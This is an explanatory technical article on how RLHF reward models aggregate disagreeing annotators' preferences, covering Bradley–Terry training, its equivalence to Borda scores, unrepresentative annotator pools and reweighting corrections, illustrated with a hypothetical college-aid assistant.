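# Combining preference judgements from an unknown population when training reward models

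## How a reward model learns from many people, and what is unknown about them

A reward model is a program that estimates, as a single number, how good people would find an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. People called annotators compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

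Annotators disagree, and a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot match all of their preferences. How much weight each view should get depends partly on how common it is among the people the assistant will serve. Developers usually don't know how common each view is, and they often don't know which annotators hold which view.

### From comparisons to a reward

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response the annotator chose, without a grade for either. Even when annotators can say how strongly they prefer a response, developers may discard that information. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

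Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a picture of noisy judgement. Each response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a fixed reward $r(x,a)$. An annotator perceives that reward plus a random error, with a separate error for each response, and picks whichever response seems better at that moment. If the errors follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the probability that the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

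$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Zeng and colleagues note that the solution becomes unique only once the reward of some reference response is known.

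Training fits the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$, which is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the winner scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It recommends the Bradley–Terry model for its simple loss, but does not claim that the model captures every source of variation in what people prefer.

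Now suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them choose $a$. With $g$ for the reward gap, the average penalty is $-p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(g))$. Its slope is $\sigma(g) - p$, so the penalty bottoms out where $\sigma(g) = p$, which means $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 80% choose $a$, the gap settles at $\log 4$, about 1.39. (With more than two responses, an idealised version of this training ranks them by Borda score, the average probability of beating another response.)

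The difference in reward is 1.39 whether every annotator picks $a$ four times in five, or four annotators in five always pick $a$ and the fifth never does. The derivation from noisy judgement describes the first case, but the loss has no term that distinguishes it from the second.

The function $r$ is normally a language model. Developers take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still treats this method as standard, with choices made by human annotators, a prompted language model, or both. The main alternative is the generative reward model, which writes its judgement as text, according to *RRC* (2026).

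The scores then have to change the assistant. An assistant's policy is the probability distribution over responses that it produces. In the classical set-up the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The best policy has a closed form:

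$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,a)/\beta\big)$$

If the starting model produces two responses equally often and their rewards differ by the 1.39 from above, the trained assistant gives the favoured response 80% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 94% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.25$. A fifth of the annotators preferred the other response, but at $\beta = 0.25$ the assistant gives it only 0.4% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a flaw in how the reward combines people's judgements can look minor when responses are scored and grow large when the assistant is trained on those scores.

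### An invented example: college aid

In a hypothetical example adapted from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money.

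In the adapted version, the assistant can omit grant information, mention it briefly, or explain it in full. Two groups of users value these responses as follows.

| Response | Value to high-income users | Value to low-income users |
|---|---|---|
| Omit | 1 | 0 |
| Brief mention | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Full explanation | 0 | 1 |

Everyone always chooses the response they value more. High-income people make up 80% of the annotators, but their share $h$ of the population that the assistant should serve is uncertain.

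Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The reward model receives only the prompt and the response. Annotators' instructions can also be hidden context, for example when a developer pools comparisons from annotators judging helpfulness with comparisons from others judging harmlessness.

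What the data can show is the win probability, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one given response to another. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines it as an average over annotators of each person's own probability of choosing that response. When people have stable preferences, as they do in the example, this is simply the fraction who prefer it. If the population falls into groups, and group $g$ has the share $s_g$, the average becomes a weighted sum:

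$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_g s_g \, P_g(a \succ b)$$

Among the annotators, the probability that "omit" beats "brief mention" is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$. The probabilities that "omit" beats "full explanation" and that "brief mention" beats "full explanation" are also 0.8, because the two groups rank the three responses in opposite orders. In the target population, all three win probabilities equal $h$. At $h = 0.5$ every comparison is a tie, and at $h = 0.3$ a 70% majority prefers the fuller response in each pair.

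More data of the same kind does not help with this. When a developer estimates a win probability $p$ from $m$ independently drawn annotators, the variance of the estimate is $p(1-p)/m$. For a win probability of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 with 100 comparisons and 0.004 with 10,000. The estimate converges to 0.8 regardless of $h$. The choices also don't show how strong each preference is. High-income users lose only 0.2 when the assistant mentions the grant briefly and lose everything when it explains the grant in full, but the data record the same choice of "omit" in both cases.

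### The people served, the people recruited and the comparisons they made

"80% high-income" could describe several populations. Suppose that the company recruited ten high-income and ten low-income people, and that the high-income recruits completed 80 comparisons each and the low-income recruits 20 each. Half of the recruits are high-income, but 800 of the 1,000 comparisons came from high-income people. The loss sums over comparisons, not people, so the annotator pool that matters for training is the set of people who supplied the data, weighted by how many comparisons each contributed. That pool is 80% high-income. The target population, the people whose preferences the developer wants the reward model to reflect, may have a different income split from both.

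A few people can supply most of the preference data. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data in their work at Anthropic. They cautioned that a high score predicts that users will prefer the assistant only if those users "are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

Weighting annotators by how many comparisons they made affects the result only if the annotators who made the most comparisons differ from the rest. In one dataset they apparently did not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports the same summary statistic with every case counting equally and with every annotator counting equally, and the results differ by less than one point in each category. This evidence covers only one dataset and one statistic. The number of conversations per annotator also varies between datasets. According to *Cultivating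 Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median annotator completed 26 conversations in the Community Alignment dataset, against 6 in the earlier PRISM dataset. Having more conversations from each annotator helps in learning what an individual wants, but in a dataset of fixed size it also means fewer individuals.

The population served is also hard to define. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models, discusses whom the models were aligned to. About 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, made the comparisons, and researchers wrote their instructions. Customers from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees supplied the prompts. Other relevant groups were the customers' own users and everyone else the models might affect. OpenAI did not claim that any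 of these groups was the right source of preferences.

Those figures are four years old, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much has changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models and that industrial practice is not public. It lists as an open question how many people are needed to represent a given population.

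Some recent evidence shows that the choice of annotators affects individual judgements. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares two annotator pools' judgements of the same items. The pools disagreed substantially on individual items but produced identical rankings of six AI models. The rankings matched largely because there were so few models; the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86. Part of the disagreement must be ordinary variation between individuals, because each pool had only two annotators, and the two in the expert pool disagreed with each other half the time. Still, a reward model learns from judgements of individual items, so a stable ranking of AI models gives little assurance that the choice of annotators won't affect it.

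### Unknown shares and unknown membership

A developer may not know what share of the target population each group makes up, or which group each annotator belongs to. These are different gaps in the developer's knowledge, though people tend to call both "unrepresentative data".

Suppose the company recorded every annotator's income but doesn't know who will use the assistant. Its records show what each group wants, but it lacks one number, $h$, which isn't in the dataset. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes population shares from official statistics or surveys and the pool's shares from the annotators themselves. Given both, reweighting the data is simple arithmetic. If no survey covers the assistant's future users, more annotation will not supply $h$.

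Now suppose instead that the company knows from enrolment figures that half of its users are low-income, but its dataset of 1,000 choices, split 80 to 20, has no information about the annotators. It knows how much weight each group should get, but not which comparisons to apply the weights to. This problem is common. *Whose Gold?* points out that HelpSteer2, a public dataset, contains aggregated scores without annotator identities, and that preference datasets which keep each annotator's labels are scarce. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that privacy is one reason not to collect or release such details. In the InstructGPT data, most comparisons had only one annotator, so for those pairs the data can't show whether annotators would have disagreed.

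Both gaps get worse because annotators differ from voters. In the standard textbook election, a fixed set of voters ranks every candidate. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, stress that each annotator judges only a small subset of responses, with no guarantee of who judges what. If low-income annotators ask most of the questions about financial aid, they could supply far more than 20% of the comparisons on that topic while still supplying 20% of the whole dataset. *MiCRo* (2025) allows for this by letting the group weights depend on the prompt, whereas the college-aid example keeps them fixed. The example also assumes that income determines what people want, but groups of people with similar preferences may not match any census category.

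### What annotators are for

So far $h$ has been a number that the company does not know. Which number it is depends on why the company consults annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of their role: they extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold some authority of their own.

If annotators extend the designers' judgement, they answer as the designers would in cases the designers have no time to decide, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne reads the InstructGPT work this way, since OpenAI selected contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. This account is most convincing for matters such as tone, because no fact settles whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, and the way a product talks to people affects the company's reputation. The account also keeps responsibility with the company,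 which cannot blame its annotators for harm the assistant does if it made the decision itself. Under this account, the annotators don't need to resemble the public, but a few designers decide for everyone.

Annotators can instead supply evidence, either about facts or about a community's standards. Whether an assistant has given the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact. The designers have no special insight into it, so they should recruit people with expertise, and agreement among those people is a good sign. Annotators need not match each group's share of the population, although a wide range of annotators may still notice harms that a narrow one would miss. Whether it is offensive to reproduce the offensive words in a popular song is a question about a community's standards, so annotators work like respondents in a poll. They should mirror the community, and the developer should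 keep the percentage as well as the majority's verdict, because disagreement is part of the finding. The case for this account is strong on both kinds of question, because designers who relied on their own opinion would be ignoring better information. Coyne places the Anthropic work under this account because Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. However, they chose their regular crowdworkers for the sophistication of their dialogues, which suits a panel of judges better than a poll.

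Authority is the most demanding of the roles. Annotators with authority give the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they have found a correct answer. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature". They must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must probably consent to their role. The account is most convincing for political controversies, where reasonable people continue to disagree and a few employees of one company have little standing to decide for everyone else. One objection is that paid workers who follow a company's instructions have no authority over that company. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that then operate independently of them. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but practice in 2022 was far from it, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose its annotators at random.

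In the college aid example, the target depends on which account is used. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the company decides whether grants belong in the answer, and $h$ is irrelevant. If their judgements are evidence about a fact, such as whether students who qualify for aid find out about it in time, the low-income annotators may well know the most, however few they are. If their judgements are evidence about what users want, $h$ is the high-income share of the users. If annotators have authority, $h$ is the high-income share of everyone entitled to a say, which could include people who will never use the assistant. Coyne adds that a small minority may deserve more influence than its numbers would give it. Unknown group shares are therefore a problem mainly for a developer who wants to know a population's preferences or be bound by them.

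Not all of these roles can be combined. Annotators can serve as both evidence and authority, as jurors do. A jury's verdict carries weight both because juries tend to get things right and because their members are randomly selected citizens. But annotators cannot serve as both authority and extension, because choosing them for their agreement with the designers removes the independence their authority would depend on. Coyne recommends separate annotation processes for separate qualities, but admits that someone must still decide how to weigh those qualities against each other. In practice, the danger is that a developer who wants the community's view will use quality checks meant for another role. Suppose the college-aid company tests its annotators against answers from its own staff, who prefer to omit the grant. Every low-income annotator would fail, and the pool would go from 80% high-income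 to 100% before training began.

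## What standard training computes when annotators disagree

Suppose the college-aid company keeps all of its annotators and trains on their choices in the usual way. With two responses, the reward gap can match the win probability exactly. Three responses have three win probabilities but only two independent reward gaps, so usually no set of rewards matches all three probabilities.

In the example, "omit" beats "brief mention" 80% of the time, "brief mention" beats "full explanation" 80% of the time, and "omit" beats "full explanation" 80% of the time. To match the first two figures, a Bradley–Terry model would need a reward gap of 1.39 for each pair. That would put "omit" 2.77 above "full explanation", which means a win probability of 94% instead of 80%. The best-fitting rewards are therefore a compromise among the three figures.

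### From the loss to the Borda score

Assume ideal conditions: the developer has unlimited comparisons and can set the score of each response without affecting any other score. Each comparison pairs two responses drawn from some distribution $D$. For a single pair, the slope of the loss was $\sigma(g) - p$, the predicted win probability minus the observed one. Raising the reward $r(y)$ of one response changes its gap with every other response at once, so the slope is now an average over opponents $z$, multiplied by how often $y$ appears:

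$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, the average probability that $y$ beats another response. The left-hand side is the reward model's prediction of that average. So the trained rewards predict each response's average win rate correctly, even where their predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

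Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(z))]$ be the predicted average win rate of a response with reward $t$. It is the same function for every response, and it always increases with $t$. Since $f(r(y))$ equals the Borda score of $y$, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the running example, "omit" has a Borda score of 0.8, "brief mention" has $(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5$, and "full explanation" has 0.2. (Some authors also count a response's comparison with itself as a tie, which changes the scores to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 but keeps the order.) By symmetry the rewards are $t$, 0 and $-t$, and the condition for "omit" is $\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 1.6$, so $t$ is about 0.97. These rewards predict that "omit" beats "brief mention" 73% of the time and "full explanation" 87% of the time. The correct figure is 80% for both, which is the average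 of the two wrong predictions. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often, the trained assistant omits the grant 66% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time at $\beta = 0.25$.

The rewards that minimise the loss may not be finite. If every annotator prefers one response to all the others, raising its reward always lowers the loss. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ on large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the observed average win rate then equals the predicted one plus $\lambda r(y)$. Both terms increase with the reward, so ranking responses by reward still gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate.

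The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, rediscovered it, and all of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues stated the connection to Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2023, treating hidden context as the source of the disagreement.

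Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the result on artificial data, where each response was a number between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 had a value equal to its number for everyone. A response of 0.8 or more was worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, depending on a hidden variable. The average value keeps rising up to 1, but the Borda score roughly halves at 0.8, and the learned rewards followed the Borda score.

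### What happens to strength of preference

The Borda score of a response can also be computed person by person, as the fraction of candidate responses that each person values less than that response, averaged over the population. Only the order of each person's values affects the score, so a low-income user who values the full explanation at 1 has the same effect as one who values it at 100 but ranks the responses in the same order.

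Average utility is the mean of how much each person values a response. Among the annotators it is 0.8 for "omit", 0.76 for "brief mention" and 0.2 for "full explanation". If low-income users valued a brief mention at 0.9 instead of 0.6, its average utility would rise to 0.82, above "omit". But no annotator would change any choices, so the rewards would stay at 0.97, 0 and −0.97.

Noisy annotators reveal slightly more, because people who care a lot choose more consistently. But the logistic curve flattens quickly. When the gap between an annotator's rewards for two options doubles from 3 to 6, their chance of picking the one they prefer rises only from 95% to 99.8%.

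In some populations the Borda ranking does match the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for populations where individuals' deviations from a response's average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, given a mild technical condition. The rankings agree because, of any two responses, the one with the higher average utility does at least as well against any third response and wins the direct comparison more than half the time.

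That describes individual taste fairly well but groups in conflict poorly. In the college-aid pool, a low-income user's value is 0.8 above average for the full explanation and 0.8 below average for "omit", so the deviations are linked. They are much smaller for the brief mention. The rankings can still happen to agree, as they do at $h = 0.8$. At $h = 0.6$, the brief mention has the highest average utility, 0.72 against 0.6 for "omit" and 0.4 for the full explanation, but "omit" has the highest Borda score.

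Majorities outvoting minorities is only part of the reason that Borda scores can rank responses differently from average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response $a$ has utility 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, $b$ has utility 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and $c$ has utility 2 for everyone. In every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Yet $b$ has a Borda score of 0.65 and $a$ only 0.6, because $b$ beats $c$ 90% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ only 60% of the time. No training method can reliably recover average utility from anonymous comparisons.

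The error may be modest in practice. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) replaced the labels in a public Anthropic dataset with the choices of three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the anonymous choices agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. Real disagreements are more complicated than preferences about length, so the error could be larger with real annotators.

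### The choice of responses to compare

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it can change when the opponents change, even if nobody's preferences do. With only the three college-aid responses, no mixture of opponents can rank "omit" below "brief mention", because "omit" does at least as well against every opponent.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the mixture does matter. Two equally common types of annotator choose between three responses with Bradley–Terry noise, and they value the responses as follows.

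| Response | Value to type A | Value to type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response beats the first with probability 50.2%. But it beats the third only 52% of the time, while the first beats the third 57% of the time. When the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally, the second response scores highest, but when the third makes up 4%, the first does. The scores of the first and second responses are nearly equal in both cases, so the error isn't large, but unlimited data would not remove it. Doubling the noise in the annotators' choices can also reverse the order.

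Shirali and colleagues work mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. The rewards implied by a DPO-trained assistant have the same Borda order, so the argument covers both methods.

The dependence on opponents arises because the Bradley–Terry model fails. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that if the model holds exactly, a single policy has the best win rate against every mixture of opponents. So if a developer resamples the comparisons and the ranking changes by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that a single reward does not describe the annotators.

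The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, offering four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated how much Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and everyone else (7%) valued each answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. When the four answers were sampled equally, the third answer on the scale had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it only second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between answers changed the Borda winner.

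They chose that question as an illustration. Across 1,519 Pew questions, most Borda rankings were stable, but some change in sampling altered the ranking in 306 (20%) and the top answer in 136. In half of the 306, a moderate change was enough, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability. The rate for preference data could be quite different, because poll answers are not chatbot responses and the values come from a model of how people choose.

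### Near-duplicate responses

Developers can change the mixture of opponents unintentionally, because language models write many of the candidate responses and tend to produce many versions of a few answers.

The college-aid example could include a fourth response, a garbled mention of the grant, which both groups value at 0.3. High-income users would prefer "omit" to this response and low-income users would not, so "omit" would beat it 80% of the time. Everyone would prefer the brief mention to it. With one garbled response in the data, the Borda score is 0.8 for "omit" and 0.67 for "brief mention". Each further garbled variant raises the brief mention's score, because the brief mention always beats it. The two responses tie with three variants, and with four the brief mention leads by 0.83 to 0.8. That may be a better outcome, depending on who the users are, but it would result from how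 often the company's language model wrote a bad answer.

Procaccia and colleagues formalise this worry as a requirement. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and adding it should barely change the rewards of existing responses. They prove that standard training doesn't meet this requirement. Anyone who can add responses to the dataset could therefore raise the reward of a response they favour by adding copies of the responses it beats.

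To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a uniqueness weight, which is the share of randomly chosen points in the space of possible responses that lie closer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. Twenty paraphrases of one answer therefore share roughly the weight that the answer would have had alone. The weighted method passes the test if win probabilities vary smoothly between similar responses. In a case study that used language models as annotators for a single prompt, adding clones changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. The study was small and had no human annotators.

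With these weights, the garbled variants would together count as about one response, and "omit" would still rank first. The developer still has to decide what makes two responses similar and which responses belong in the space, and Halpern and colleagues observe that the guarantee is only as good as those choices.

### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers ask several annotators about each pair and train only on the majority's answer. Halpern and colleagues list several prominent projects that discarded the minority's choices as noise. Discarding them changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Every recorded win probability becomes 1 or 0, so a response's Borda score becomes the fraction of other responses that it beats by majority, which is the score the Copeland rule ranks by.

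For the college-aid company, the scores become 1, 0.5 and 0. The order is the same, but the 80% cannot be recovered from the labels, because a pool that was 51% high-income would produce the same labels as one that was 99% high-income. A company that kept only these labels could not correct them after learning $h$. "Omit" now wins all its comparisons, so its reward rises until the penalty on large scores stops it, and the assistant omits the grant more often than it would have with the original data.

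The one clear advantage of the Copeland rule is that it always ranks a response first if that response beats every other by majority. The Borda score does not guarantee this.

Data with one annotator per pair look much the same, since each pair again has a result of 1 or 0. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities in this case. But one annotator's choice is weak evidence of what most people prefer. If the company drew one annotator at random for each college-aid pair, "omit" would win both of its comparisons only 64% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar prompts would probably average out this random variation, bringing its ranking back towards the Borda ranking.

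### When responses cannot have independent scores

The derivation assumed that each response has its own free score. In that case, training preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then anyone who would choose $b$ over a third response would also choose $a$ over it, so $a$ has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. As a result, the best-fitting reward can rank response B above response A even when every annotator prefers A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses, when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features. A reward model computes such a sum if the developer trains only its final layer.

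Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens using an example with only one annotator. The labels and numbers here are added for illustration. Suppose each response has a clarity score and an accuracy score, and the annotator gives accuracy twice the weight of clarity. Response $a$ scores (1, 0), $b$ scores (0, 0) and $c$ scores (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator likes $a$ best and very slightly prefers $c$ to $b$. The reward model needs its own two weights, whose squares must add up to 1.

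Two of the three comparisons, $a$ against $b$ and $a$ against $c$, involve a large difference in clarity. The comparison between $b$ and $c$ involves differences of only 0.01, so it hardly affects the loss. The loss is therefore lowest when nearly all the weight is on clarity. But the reward model then scores $c$ below $b$, even though the only annotator prefers $c$ to $b$.

When annotators split on a pair, a large reward gap produces a high loss whichever way it points. Their disagreement therefore keeps the best weights small, even if the developer sets no limit on them. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences, then have the most influence on the weights. They can outweigh a unanimous preference about a small or rare difference.

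A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy construct examples for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree in which two blocs of annotators agree on only one pair, and the reward gets that pair wrong. They do the same for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, given suitable limits on the parameters. They also find that weighted-sum rewards do respect unanimity when the comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally and the two items in every pair are the same distance apart. Ordinary preference data won't meet those conditions, although a developer could select or reweight comparisons to come closer.

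These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often they do in reward models built from language models. Unanimity is also rare when many people judge the same pair. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer with several annotators per pair can check for such failures by looking for pairs where all the annotators agreed with each other but the reward model disagreed with them.

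### Broad acceptability, and why the brief mention still loses

The Borda rule has some merits for RLHF, although nobody chose it for them. A response earns a high Borda score by being acceptable in many comparisons, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so a compromise can rank above a response that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. This is sensible for an assistant that has to give everyone the same answer. The rule also ignores strength of preference, which can be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

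In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2, so red is the Borda winner even though three of the five people put blue first. The paper presents this result as counterintuitive, but the example can also support choosing red, because two people put blue last and nobody put red last.

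Critics usually complain that the rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the rule could help explain why some assistants feel like "the safe average". This is plausible, but deliberate safety training would give the same impression, so the impression alone is weak evidence that the rule is responsible.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the complaint with summaries of different lengths. One type of user values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. A second type values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0. A third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. The three types are equally common, so long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and medium ones 1, but medium has the highest Borda score. The margin depends on how noisy the choices are. With Bradley–Terry noise, medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons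 with each of the others. If people always chose the summary they valued more, medium would win two thirds.

The brief mention of the Pell Grant never wins outright, although it resembles the medium summary as a compromise. One group ranks the medium summary first, whereas both income groups rank the brief mention second. Each person prefers the brief mention to exactly one of the other two responses, so its Borda score is 0.5 whatever the income split. "Omit" scores $h$ and "full explanation" scores $1-h$, so at least one of them always scores 0.5 or more, and the brief mention can only tie, when $h = 0.5$.

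By average utility, the brief mention is the best of the three whenever $h$ is between one third and three quarters. The comparisons can't show this, because they don't record how much anyone values a response. Correcting the income split in the company's data can change the winner from "omit" to "full explanation", but it can't make the brief mention win as long as the company compares only these three responses.

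## Correcting for an annotator pool that does not match the target population

Suppose the college-aid company surveys its users and finds that 60% are high-income, but high-income people made 80% of its comparisons. Because it recorded each annotator's income, it can give comparisons from low-income annotators more weight in training. Survey researchers routinely correct samples this way. The weights are easy to compute, but they only remove differences that the recorded characteristics capture, and the annotators can differ from the users in other ways.

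### How a pool comes to differ from the users

Annotators are people who know the work exists, have time for it and accept the pay. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Outside Britain and the United States, the platform's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America, so the researchers ran 33 separate country studies with quotas. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. In late 2023, 89% described themselves as at least somewhat familiar with language models, a characteristic that census targets do not cover.

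Quality checks then affect which annotators stay in the pool. Coyne's objection to using the wrong quality check also applies to checks of how often annotators agree with each other. In the college-aid pool, a high-income annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 80% of the time and a low-income annotator about 20% of the time, so a 50% cut-off would remove every low-income annotator.

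The prompts can also differ between groups, especially if annotators write their own. Kirk and colleagues sorted PRISM's opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' characteristics predicted what they asked about. About 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. For example, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Black participants talked less about climate change than white participants did. The differences were moderate, since every topic attracted a mixture of people.

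Finally, the loss weights each comparison equally, so annotators who contribute more comparisons have more influence on the reward model. The table's figures for three public datasets come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, except the average number of comparisons per annotator, which is calculated from them.

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
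|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices linked to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators in demographically balanced subsets | None | 473 | 2,215 |

Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its balanced subsets match the population on age, gender and ethnicity but not on education or region, and more than a third of the annotators are not in these subsets. Meta hired annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, while PRISM paid £9 an hour, so the two projects probably attracted different kinds of people even within the same country.

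These datasets are unusually well documented. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that there is little information about who annotates most reward datasets. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's crowdworkers as largely white, but that description is too coarse to compute weights from.

### Weighting the Bradley–Terry loss

The simplest correction is post-stratification. The developer divides annotators into groups and gives each comparison a weight equal to its group's share of the target population, $q_g$, divided by the group's share of the pool, $s_g$:

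$$w_g = \frac{q_g}{s_g}, \qquad L = \frac{\sum_j w_{g(j)}\big[-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner},j} - r_{\text{loser},j})\big]}{\sum_j w_{g(j)}}$$

Here $g(j)$ is the group of the annotator who made comparison $j$. A group that supplied a fraction $s_g$ of the comparisons now contributes $s_g w_g = q_g$ of the loss, as it would in a pool that matched the population.

For the college-aid company, the weight is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$ for high-income annotators and $0.4/0.2 = 2$ for low-income annotators. Of 1,000 comparisons, the 800 from high-income people count as 600 and the 200 from low-income people count as 400. The weighting lowers all three win probabilities from 0.8 to 0.6.

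A developer can also divide each annotator's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, so that everyone within a group counts equally. In the earlier version of the example, the company recruited ten people from each income group, and the high-income recruits did four times as much work. Counting each person equally makes the pool half high-income, so the group weights become $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ and $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, which produce the same 60:40 split.

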